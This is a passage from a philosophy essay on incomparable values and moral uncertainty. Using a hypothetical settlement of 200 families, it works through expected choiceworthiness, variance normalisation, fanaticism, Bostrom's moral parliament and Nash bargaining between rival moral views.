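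Chang says that if Hannah's options are on a par, she can commit to one or drift into it. Committing means putting herself behind some feature of a life, such as the fellowship of the commune, which creates a new reason for her to choose that life. Drifting means going along with what is easiest or what her parents would like. Neither is irrational, but Chang thinks that people make themselves who they are by committing. The theory is about one person's will. It is less clear how 200 families could commit, because some of them would be drifting even if they all swore an oath.

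The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks that whenever values cannot be fully compared, the comparison is vague. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs will not settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that equal sharing is better for Hannah. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome supports this with a story about Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe route to Britain. The next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a dangerous one. Each choice looks permissible, yet he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

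If the options are truly incomparable, Broome can find nothing that the student necessarily did wrong. Treating the comparison as vague gives a better answer. "Better" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and on each of them, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. So one of his choices was wrong, even if there is no fact about which. Permissibility also comes in degrees on this view, so the more dangerous the route, the more the student should lean towards staying. Broome would tell Hannah that perhaps neither choice is definitely permissible, but that she should still lean towards an option as its details improve and away from it as they get worse.

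This is an advantage, because it seems odd that a worse route should leave the student exactly as free to go. Broome's general case is less secure. He once relied on the principle that if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then it is true that B is better. He now accepts that this principle has exceptions. Chang also objects that if the answer is merely indeterminate, people could settle the matter arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard such choices are. But people find it hard to draw an arbitrary line when a great deal depends on it.

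### A partial ranking

People can rule out some options without settling this dispute. Suppose the families agree that only security, freedom and fellowship matter, and score each arrangement out of ten on each of the three.

| | Security | Freedom | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal sharing | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| B: private earnings | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C: equal sharing with no reserve for bad harvests | 4 | 3 | 6 |

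A is at least as good as C on every count and better on two, so A dominates C. The families can rule out C without deciding how much freedom is worth in units of security. They need only the order of the arrangements on each count, not numerical scores. Raz, Chang and Broome could all agree that A is better than C. But A and B remain unranked, because A is better on security and fellowship while B is better on freedom.

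B doesn't dominate C, because C has more fellowship. So the families could move from A to B, and later from B to C, without ever choosing something worse than what they had, and still end up with an arrangement that is definitely worse than A. This happened to Sartre's student. Broome once suggested that people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply, that careers go well only if people stick with them for a while. The same is surely true of communes, so a community that keeps switching gets little of what made either arrangement attractive.

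Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that is not worse than another available option. Andreou, in *Incommensurability and Hardness*, contrasts it with Isaac Levi's stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best on some reasonable way of evaluating them all. Both rules allow A and B and exclude C, but they can disagree about the mixed arrangement. Suppose it scores 6 for security, 5 for freedom and 5 for fellowship. A and B each score lower than it on at least one count, so Sen's rule allows it. But the average of A and B is 6.5, 6 and 5.5, which is higher on every count, so however the families weight the counts, either A or B will have a higher total than the mixed arrangement. If adding up weighted scores is the only reasonable method, Levi's rule forbids the mixed arrangement. A family that cares most about avoiding a very low score on any count would still choose it, because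 its lowest score is 5, while A has a 3 and B a 4.

Dominance is reliable only if the families can rank the arrangements on each count. The companionship of a dining hall and that of a busy market may be on a par, meaning that neither is worse but they are not equal. A small advantage in security then need not make one arrangement better overall. Hedden shows that a rule requiring an option to be only "not worse" on the other counts, instead of "at least as good", leads to circular rankings.

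Options that can't be ranked also make it harder to choose when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose two ships will each take Hannah to a settlement determined by a coin toss. The first takes her to a commune on heads and a market town on tails, both with a good well. The second takes her to a market town on heads and a commune on tails, neither with a good well. However the coin lands, she can't say that the first ship took her somewhere better than the second would have, but only the first guarantees her a good well. Caspar Hare, who devised the puzzle, thinks she should take the first ship. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports little consensus.

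### Ruling out slavery

Dominance rules out surprisingly little. The more things the families count, the easier it is for a bad arrangement to come first on one of them. If someone also counted simplicity and C came first on it, dominance would no longer rule out C. A town that keeps slaves gives its masters leisure, and may do better on leisure than any decent arrangement on the list.

The simplest reason to exclude it still is the size of the gap. Hardly anyone hesitates to rank Mozart above Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter, although they worked in different arts. Likewise, a life of bondage is a far greater loss than some extra leisure is a gain. A pluralist can say this without giving freedom priority over everything else, and so avoid what Bourke calls the "priority problem" of political arguments from pluralism.

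In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 lecture, Berlin said that the ends people can live by are many but not infinite, since other human beings must be able to understand them. He thought that societies share a minimum of values without which they could hardly survive. Few people today, he said, would defend slavery, ritual murder or torture for profit, and he saw no justification for compromise about them. His argument against slavery relies too heavily on agreement. Slaveholding societies lasted for centuries, and Aristotle defended the practice. If the families had founded their settlement in ancient Greece and relied on what most people accepted, they would have wrongly concluded that slavery was permissible.

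Berlin made a better argument in his 1958 lecture, which is that treating people as objects without wills of their own denies what makes them human. This argument does not depend on how many people agree with it. Slaveholders could not consistently reply that slaves are not fully human, because their own laws implied otherwise. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, pointed out that Virginia punished dozens of crimes with death if a black man committed them. Nobody makes such laws for cattle, and Douglass took them as an admission that a slave is a moral and responsible being.

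These arguments are strongest against the worst arrangements. Suppose the commune lets anyone leave but keeps everything they have put into the common fund. That isn't slavery, and members may have accepted the rule freely when they joined. But ten years later, a couple with four children and no savings might not be able to afford to leave.

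## Weighing rival moral views by probability and stakes

After ruling out slavery, the families still have to choose between equal sharing, private earnings and the mixed arrangement. Suppose that after a winter of argument they have a credence of 0.6 in Equality, the moral view behind equal sharing, and 0.4 in Independence, the moral view behind private earnings. For now, we can treat the settlement as a single decision-maker with these credences.

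### Following the most probable view

The simplest policy is to act on whichever view has the highest credence, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this policy, the families should share everything equally, because Equality is more probable than Independence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already handle moral uncertainty this way. They call themselves Kantians or libertarians and try to do what their theory requires.

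The policy gives strange results when people draw finer distinctions. Suppose the families realise that Equality has two versions, one concerned with equal incomes and one with equal security, and find them equally likely. Each version has a credence of 0.3, so Independence becomes the favourite at 0.4, and under the policy the families should choose private earnings. Yet both versions of Equality recommend equal sharing, and the families have learned nothing that supports private earnings.

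In 2014 Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that two moral views count as the same only if you are certain they will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this rule would leave real people with hardly any credence in their favourite view. In their example, Tracy is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, but she doesn't know exactly how much more. The rule therefore splits her credence among 98 versions at 1% each. All of them recommend the more equal of two distributions, but Tracy has to choose the less equal one because she gives utilitarianism 2%, more than any single version of prioritarianism. Gustafsson answers that anyone who thinks the 98 versions belong together must have a better way of grouping views in mind, and that My Favourite Theory could adopt it. That is a fair reply, but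 Tracy can't act on it until she knows how to group the views.

She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right, however she divides up the views that support it. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favourite Option. They object that it still ignores how much is at stake. They imagine Susan, who has three options and thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. The first option is permissible if it does matter and extremely wrong if it doesn't, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong.

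### Multiplying credence by choiceworthiness

Taking stakes into account requires a rule that looks at how good each option is on each view. The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × CW(A, T)

Here P(T) is the credence in a moral view T, CW(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that view, and Σ is the sum over all the views. For the settlement, the numbers might look like this:

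| | Equality (credence 0.6) | Independence (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Private earnings | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Mixed arrangement | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |

The mixed arrangement gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 and wins, though neither view ranks it first.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a column matter, so a score of 0 does not mean that an arrangement is worthless. If the mixed arrangement scores 7 on Equality, it is exactly as good on that view as a lottery with a 70% chance of equal sharing and a 30% chance of private earnings. The families could find the scores by asking which lotteries they would accept if they were sure of Equality, and then which they would accept if they were sure of Independence.

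Decision theorists commonly recommend this kind of averaging when people are unsure about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should do the same when they are unsure about morality. It makes sense to assign a probability to Equality even though, if it is true, it could not have been false, just as it makes sense to assign probabilities to the digits of π. A friend might offer you a dollar if the thousandth digit is 7. If you don't know the digit, it is reasonable to pay up to ten cents for the bet, even though the digit could not have been different.

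They also describe Sophie, who will not eat any animal that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to have for dinner. These examples make a good case that people can use credences in moral views like any other credences, but they don't establish that the numbers in the two columns can be added together.

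### Comparing the stakes

If we triple Independence's scores, equal sharing gets 0, private earnings 30 and the mixed arrangement 18. The totals become 6, 12 and 11.4, so private earnings now have the highest total. Yet Independence still ranks the three arrangements in the same order and recommends the same lotteries, so the new scores represent the view as well as the old ones did.

The families therefore need a rate for converting units of Independence into units of Equality. The mixed arrangement ranks first if one unit of Independence is worth between 0.75 and about 2.6 units of Equality. Equal sharing ranks first below that range, and private earnings rank first above it. Setting this rate is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and neither moral view specifies what the rate should be.

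Finding something that rival moral views agree on doesn't always provide a common measure for comparing them. MacAskill and colleagues show this even for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which are closely related. Suppose a drug would give Betty, who is sixteen, nine more years of life. For a utilitarian the drug is worth 25 − 16 = 9 units. For a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length, it is worth 5 − 4 = 1 unit. Both agree that saving Betty and Annie, who is also sixteen, is twice as good as saving one of them, so we might set 1 prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are both sixty-four, the same reasoning gives an exchange rate nearly twice as high.

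Other comparisons seem easy. Most people would accept that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they do not. Comparison works best when two views differ on a single question, such as whether the children's shares should count, whereas Equality and Independence differ on almost everything.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that MacAskill and colleagues try to make sense of such comparisons by proposing a universal scale of choiceworthiness that does not belong to any particular moral view. If such a scale exists, Independence with tripled scores is a separate view, on which the same things matter three times as much. The families must then divide their credence between the ordinary version and the tripled one. It is hard to see how, because both versions imply the same choice in every case, for the same reasons.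 Baker thinks people could only fall back on raw intuition.

### Giving each view an equal say

When moral views share no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues want a procedure that favours none of them, so that a view's influence depends only on its credence. Ted Lockhart had suggested treating every view's best option as equally good and every view's worst option as equally bad. The scores in the settlement's table already run from 0 to 10 on both views, so Lockhart's rule would not change them.

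MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's rule gives too much influence to views that sort everything into right and wrong. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act forces ten billion people to live in agony, and has 1% credence in a view on which every lie is absolutely wrong. If we apply the rule to all possible acts, lying becomes as bad as causing all that agony. The rule then forbids Sophie to lie to a murderer at her door, even if her credence in the absolute view were only one in a hundred million.

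They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a view's scores spread around their average. The three arrangements average 5.67 on Equality, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.19, and 5.33 on Independence, with a standard deviation of 4.11. We subtract each view's average from its scores, divide by its standard deviation, and weight the results by credence as before.

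| | Equality, normalised | Independence, normalised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1.03 | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| Private earnings | −1.35 | 1.14 | −0.36 |
| Mixed arrangement | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The mixed arrangement scores highest again. Tripling Independence's scores now makes no difference, because its standard deviation triples too. There is a reason to use variance. A view that scores every option the same can't influence the decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a view's scores are from being all equal.

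However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose someone proposes letting the first ten families own all the land and charge the others rent. This scores −20 on Equality and 5 on Independence. The low score increases the spread on Equality, so the gaps between the original three arrangements count for less on that view. Private earnings now win with 0.57, against 0.48 for the mixed arrangement.

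MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of dependence because the alternative is to normalise over all conceivable options, which nobody could list. They add that tactical voting isn't a worry, since moral theories can't misreport their rankings. That is true for one conscientious person thinking alone, but in a meeting of 200 families, anyone who wanted private earnings could propose the landlords' scheme as a tactic.

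Baker objects that normalising ignores the stakes. Suppose you have equal credence in Peter Singer's view that we must give a great deal to people in desperate need, and in Dudeism, a joke religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that we should take it easy. Most of your time and money should surely go to the needy, but normalising gives Dudeism equal weight. A defender could reply that if one view obviously involves higher stakes, the two are comparable after all and we shouldn't normalise them. I think this is the right reply for Singer and Dudeism, but it means the families must first decide whether Equality and Independence are comparable, and people who strongly favour one view will tend to think its stakes are obviously higher.

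### A plan that is worse on every view

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, partly because it needs no exchange rate, but in 2022 he argued against it, also without relying on one. Suppose the families have a credence of 0.5 in each view. They know that a letter is coming with a new argument that will raise their credence in one of the views to 0.6, but they don't know which view.

Whether the letter favours Equality or Independence, they will choose between a strict rule that scores 5 on the favoured view and 1 on the other, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, they should choose the strict rule, because it is slightly better on the view that has just become more probable.

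Suppose that Equality is true. Given the families' credences, the letter then has a 0.6 chance of favouring Equality and a 0.4 chance of favouring Independence. Always choosing the strict rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to Equality, while always compromising has a value of 4. The calculation is the same if Independence is true. Before they open the letter, the families can therefore be certain that they are following the worse plan, whichever view is correct. The news also determines which choice they face, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson has a more complicated case without this feature.

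They could commit in advance to keeping the compromise, but then they would stop following their favourite theory once the letter came. Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option and to normalising by variance. The reason is simple if we normalise only over the options at hand. With two options, the gap between 5 and 4 becomes as large as the gap between 1 and 4, so we always follow the more probable view.

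Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the trap at any exchange rate, as long as the families stick to one rate. A plan that is worse on every view has a lower total however they weight the views. This gives them a good reason to settle on an exchange rate, but doesn't help them choose which one.

### Views that only rank

Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the missing exchange rate the "easy problem". Carr is optimistic about solving it, perhaps by spreading credence directly over how choiceworthy each option might be, without going through moral theories. The hard problem is that some views may only rank options, which leaves no units for an exchange rate to convert. For example, a settler might believe that cheating the common fund is worse than being idle, and that there is no fact about how much worse.

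For such views, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda Rule, a voting method in which an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. If we keep only the rankings from the settlement's table, equal sharing gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, the mixed arrangement gets 0 and private earnings get −0.4. Equal sharing wins because the rule ignores that the mixed arrangement was a close second on Equality and a much better compromise. Carr objects that such voting rules treat every view as if it only ranked options. Assigning made-up scores to a view that does only rank options has the opposite fault, because it gives the view commitments it doesn't have.

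Carr also doubts that a view which only ranks acts deserves any credence. Such a view could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and rank both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the bombing was much worse. More plausibly, a moral view implies something about the size of these differences, but not enough to give exact numbers. Carr would represent this with a range, just as an accurate answer to a question about Chile's latitude is 17 to 56 degrees south rather than a single number.

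Suppose the mixed arrangement scores anywhere from 2 to 9 on Independence's scale. Its expected choiceworthiness then runs from 5 to 7.8, while equal sharing stays at 6 and private earnings at 4. The families can reject private earnings, but it is indeterminate whether the mixed arrangement beats equal sharing. If Independence only ranked the options, the ranges would have no limits, and Carr admits that some decision rules would then forbid hardly anything.

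*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) raises a more sweeping objection. It presents impossibility results on which expected choiceworthiness is undefined, given reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. Côté also concludes, more generally, that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. Since the results start from a minimal definition, a defender of expected choiceworthiness might require more of a moral theory before giving it any credence, as Carr does with views that only rank options. But people unsure about morality may also be unsure what a moral theory must be like.

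### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Even with a common scale, a very improbable view can determine the choice. Suppose the families have a credence of 0.001 in a religious view on which letting any household keep its own income is a monstrous sin. On this view, equal sharing scores 0 and the other two arrangements score −10,000. The expected choiceworthiness of the mixed arrangement falls from 6.6 to about −3.4, and equal sharing wins easily, even though the families are 99.9% sure that the religious view is false.

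Philosophers call this fanaticism. Baker compares it to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to create an astronomical amount of value if you hand over your wallet. You barely believe the stranger, but if the promise is big enough, the expected value of handing over the wallet is enormous. Infinite stakes are worse, because if one view scores an option at plus infinity and another at minus infinity, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

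Even a familiar moral view can decide what we should do when we think it very unlikely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Hedden's example involving total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which values happiness per person. Suppose we treat a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness as equally important. If we could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness, we should do it unless we were more than 99.99999999% sure that average utilitarianism is right.

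MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism already arises when people are unsure about facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. One solution is to limit how much anything can matter, but anyone who gives some credence to a moral view without such a limit has to include that view in the calculation. Another is to ignore possibilities we know to be false. We may know the mugger is lying, but we do not know that every moral view with enormous stakes is false.

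Baker counts avoiding fanaticism as an advantage of some rival methods, such as letting moral views bargain. But Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it has severe drawbacks. Wilkinson asks whether it is better to save one life for certain or to fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Anyone who always prefers the safe option must, for example, let their ranking of such gambles depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. That seems absurd, though many people would find it easier to accept than handing their wallet to the mugger.

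### Desires in place of choiceworthiness

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) argues that the problems of ranking, comparison and fanaticism all arise because expected choiceworthiness takes its numbers from the moral views rather than from what a person wants, the source ordinary decision theory uses. Makins would therefore replace an option's choiceworthiness on each view with how much the person would desire the option on the supposition that the view is true, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

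A lottery winner is deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to close family. The winner has 0.4 credence in an impartial view that scores the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and 0.6 credence in a view that puts family first and scores them at 40 and 60. Weighting the scores by credence gives an expected choiceworthiness of 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But the winner's desires may not match these scores. If the impartial view were true, the winner might still feel the pull of family, and desire the charity gift at 60 and the family gift at 40. If the family-first view were true, those desires might be 20 and 60. Weighted by the same credences, the totals are then 36 for the charity and 52 for the family.

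All the numbers now measure how strongly one person desires things, so the moral views don't need an exchange rate between them. The method also works for a rule without numbers, such as the commandment against false witness, because people can imagine that it is binding and ask themselves how much they would then want to tell the truth. A fanatical view cannot dominate the decision unless the person would care that much if it were true. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare desires held under different suppositions. Makins replies that people do it all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach much more if it is sunny than if it rains.

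This is a good account of how someone can act consistently, but the families wanted to know how to take morality seriously while unsure what it requires, not only how to get what they want. A slaveholder who thinks slavery is probably wrong, but would hardly care if it were, can follow Makins's rule perfectly. Makins accepts this and says that such a person may still deserve moral criticism. Because the settlement is made up of 200 families with their own desires, someone also has to compare the strength of one family's desires with another's, much as James's rule of satisfying demands required.

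### Where the credences come from

All these methods, from My Favourite Theory to Makins's, need somebody to supply the credences. MacAskill and colleagues deliberately leave aside which credences people ought to have in particular moral theories. In the settlement, a small change in credence could change which arrangement wins. With the scores in the first table, the mixed arrangement wins if the credence in Equality is between about 0.36 and 0.67, but equal sharing wins at 0.7. A careful person can easily be unsure whether 0.6 or 0.7 is right, so the families may want to learn more before they commit.

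They might get the 0.6 by counting believers, if 120 of the 200 families believe in Equality. But that measures only how popular the view is, and relying on popularity was also the weakness of Berlin's argument against slavery. It would be better to rely on how convincing each view seems after long reflection, though that depends partly on the values people grew up with. The table also gives no credence to ways of life that nobody has yet imagined.

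The formula is still useful because it keeps people from ignoring a view merely because they think it is probably false, and it makes them say how much they think is at stake. However, it can rank arrangements only after someone has decided how much credence each moral view deserves. A family that grew up in a commune might give Equality a credence of 0.8, while a family of traders might give it 0.2. Both could do the arithmetic correctly, but the first would recommend equal sharing and the second private earnings.

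## Letting rival moral views vote or bargain

Even if all 200 families agree on their credences, they still need an exchange rate between Equality and Independence before they can add up the scores. Some philosophers avoid the exchange rate by imagining a negotiation between representatives of the different moral views. A view that the families find more probable gets more representatives, or its representatives get more resources to bargain with.

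### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. For the families, a parliament with 100 seats would have 60 delegates for Equality and 40 for Independence.

Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 could ignore the 40 and pass equal sharing. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, as if someone drew a single ballot from a hat. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The delegates' false belief gives the majority a reason to compromise, and the families never have to choose by lottery.

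Delegates can also trade votes on different questions. Bostrom imagines someone who is 90% confident in egoism, the view that you should pursue only your own good, and 10% confident in total utilitarianism. The few utilitarian delegates would concede most issues to win the one they care about most. The person might therefore live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

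Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of animals like pigs also matters but not that of clams, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because most delegates strongly object to the pie, some strongly object to the clams, and none strongly object to the curry. But the curry is the worst option for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, so they have no reason to vote for it unless they get something in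 return. The result depends on whether the other 60 unite behind it.

### Bargaining over the settlement

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash instead of a vote. The formula starts from the disagreement point, the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. Suppose the families would then hold a lottery, with a 60% chance of equal sharing and a 40% chance of private earnings. By the scores in the settlement's payoff table, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on Equality and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on Independence. The mixed arrangement scores 7 on Equality and 6 on Independence, so both sides gain by agreeing to it.

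When several agreements would benefit everyone, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of gains. For the mixed arrangement, the product is (7 − 6) × (6 − 4) = 2. Multiplying favours an even division, since gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16 while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of only 12. Nash showed in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions:

1. Rescaling a bargainer's scores doesn't change the result.
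2. No available option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
3. Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
4. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give more probable views more weight by raising each gain to the power of the credence. For an option A, the families would maximise

N(A) = (E(A) − E(d))^0.6 × (I(A) − I(d))^0.4

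where E and I are the scores on Equality and Independence, and d is the disagreement point.

If we triple Independence's scores, the mixed arrangement scores 18 on that view and the lottery scores 12, so the gain rises from 2 to 6. The gain from every other agreement also triples on that view, so the same option still has the largest product. When the families maximised expected choiceworthiness, the same change made private earnings win.

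This is an advantage only if nobody can compare the stakes across moral views. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd argues that nobody can. When people say that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights, Lloyd takes them to mean that, on a view that grants such rights, killing an animal is much closer in wrongness to killing a human. That comparison is made within a single view, so it needs no common scale. But if some stakes can be compared across views, Nash's formula leaves out something important.

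### Giving each view a share of the resources

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Ergo*, 2025) begins with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a moral view that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. It seems natural for her to split the money in proportion to her credences, which the paper calls Proportionality. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seldom supports such a split. If Jane has a 60% credence in the view that favours deworming, and each view implies that its own charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming.

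Lloyd's property-rights approach treats each view as owning a share of the person's money and time, in proportion to the person's credence in that view. Each view may spend its share as it likes or trade with the others. Plant (2022) explored a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*. Jane's two views have nothing to offer each other, so she splits the money between them. In the same way, the families could put 60% of each harvest into the common fund and let households keep the other 40%.

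Splitting the money is sometimes wasteful. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If one owner pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, the effects cancel out, and on both views Jane might as well have done nothing. But both views imply that malaria nets are a good use of money, though not the best, so the owners would sign a contract to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose between such contracts using Nash's original, unweighted product, with the proportional split as the disagreement point.

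Contracts can also cover later decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, the owners representing two equally probable views each control half of 100 units of money now and half of another 100 later. One view mostly values something sold only now, and the other something sold only later. If each owner spends their own half both times, the result scores 750 on both views. If one owner spends all of the first 100 and the other all of the second, the result scores 1,100 on both. If the person's credences change in between, Lloyd thinks they should act as if they had always had the new ones, so that they don't have to repay a view they have abandoned.

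Nash's formula requires numbers, but Lloyd has a method that also works for views that only rank options. Each owner lists its favourite outcome, then adds the next best, and so on, until some outcome is on every list. Outcomes that are worse for anyone than having no agreement don't count. Equality's owner would list equal sharing first, and Independence's owner would list private earnings first. Both would add the mixed arrangement next, so they would settle on that.

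People can divide money, land and working hours, but many choices are all or nothing. The families can't give 60% of the final say in a dispute to the general meeting and 40% to a judge. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each view a lottery ticket whose chance of winning matches its credence, and letting the views make deals before the draw. They discuss someone with a 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. The views have no deal to make in this case, so the person would have a 10% chance of pushing the man. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

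They also offer a version without the draw, in which the person does whatever was most likely to win, and so does not push. But then the more probable view always wins when no compromise is available. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* points out that the parliament has this problem too. If one view implies that A is vastly worse than B, and a slightly more probable view implies that A is a tiny bit better, the parliament chooses A when there is nothing else to trade.

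### What happens if the talks fail

When workers and an employer negotiate, everyone knows that the alternative to agreement is a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral views do not literally negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Somebody has to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point, and the choice can decide the result. The table applies the weighted formula to the settlement and counts lotteries as possible agreements.

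| If the talks fail | Value on Equality, Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 60/40 lottery between the two favourites | 6, 4 | Mixed arrangement, but with a 1-in-15 chance of equal sharing instead |
| Each side gets its worst outcome | 0, 0 | Mixed arrangement |
| Households keep what they earn, as they did before | 0, 10 | Private earnings |
| Each side gets its worst outcome, after someone has proposed the landlords' scheme | −20, 0 | A lottery with a 64% chance of private earnings and a 36% chance of the mixed arrangement |

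If households keep their earnings when the talks fail, the side bargaining for Independence already has everything it wants and will not agree to anything else. The families then end up with private earnings, even though they think Equality is more probable.

The landlords' scheme, in which the first ten families own all the land, weakens Equality's position by making the disagreement point much worse for its side. Proposing the scheme as a tactic therefore works here, as it did when the families normalised the scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to work out each side's worst outcome after removing any option that is worse than some alternative on every view. The mixed arrangement beats the landlords' scheme on both views, so the scheme is ignored and the disagreement point returns to 0 and 0.

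In the first row, credence counts twice because it sets both the odds of the lottery and the weights in the formula. The unweighted product would give exactly the mixed arrangement. One participant in the *Polymath* discussion suggests using credence only once, either by having the views bargain as equals from a lottery that reflects credence or by giving more probable views more bargaining power from a neutral starting point. That seems right, and in the settlement both methods lead to the mixed arrangement.

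### Small views and split views

Using the lottery as the disagreement point causes a problem when there are more than two views. The religious view described earlier, which has a credence of 0.001, holds that letting any household keep its own income is a monstrous sin. Its representative gains nothing by claiming enormous stakes, because rescaling makes no difference. But Nash's solution allows only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point. On the religious view, the lottery is better than the mixed arrangement because it has about a 60% chance of avoiding sin, while the mixed arrangement has none. The representative can therefore block the mixed arrangement, which leaves the families with the lottery, or with equal sharing if they choose the option most likely to win it. Equal sharing also had the highest expected choiceworthiness once the families took the religious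 view into account.

In a parliament of 1,000, the other 999 delegates could outvote the religious one. Bargainers could also avoid the veto if some of them could make a deal without the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues let pairs of views make deals, but they work through the formula only for cases with two views.

Splitting a view into several similar versions can change what My Favourite Theory recommends. It doesn't change what a parliament decides, because 60 delegates have the same number of votes whether they belong to one party or two. The weighted product also stays the same, since x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. But the unweighted product can change. If Equality has two identical bargainers, its gain counts twice, and the result changes from the mixed arrangement to a lottery with a 1-in-9 chance of equal sharing. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the two products unimportant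 for their purposes, but anyone who uses the unweighted one needs a rule for counting views.

### Threats between delegates

Suppose the 40 delegates for Independence announce that they will vote for the landlords' scheme unless the others accept private earnings. If Equality's delegates refuse and believe the lottery is real, they expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. That is worse than the 0 they would get from private earnings, so they should give in. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Independence's delegates, who would expect only 0.4 × 5 = 2 instead of the 4 they would expect from voting for private earnings, but they won't have to carry it out if the other side believes them.

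In a comment reproduced in the *Polymath* discussion, Bostrom says that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, but admits that he has not fully specified this rule. *Metanormative Methods*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also leaves open whether to allow extortion and how to prohibit it. One solution is to stipulate that, without a deal, all delegates vote for their own favourite option. They could still refuse a deal, but they could not threaten to vote for something they like less just because the other side hates it. Nobody could enforce this in a real meeting of 200 families.

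### Settling for second best

Like Jill prescribing drug A, families who choose the mixed arrangement would know that it was not the best option. Their choice can still be sensible, but it's less clear that compromise is valuable in itself.

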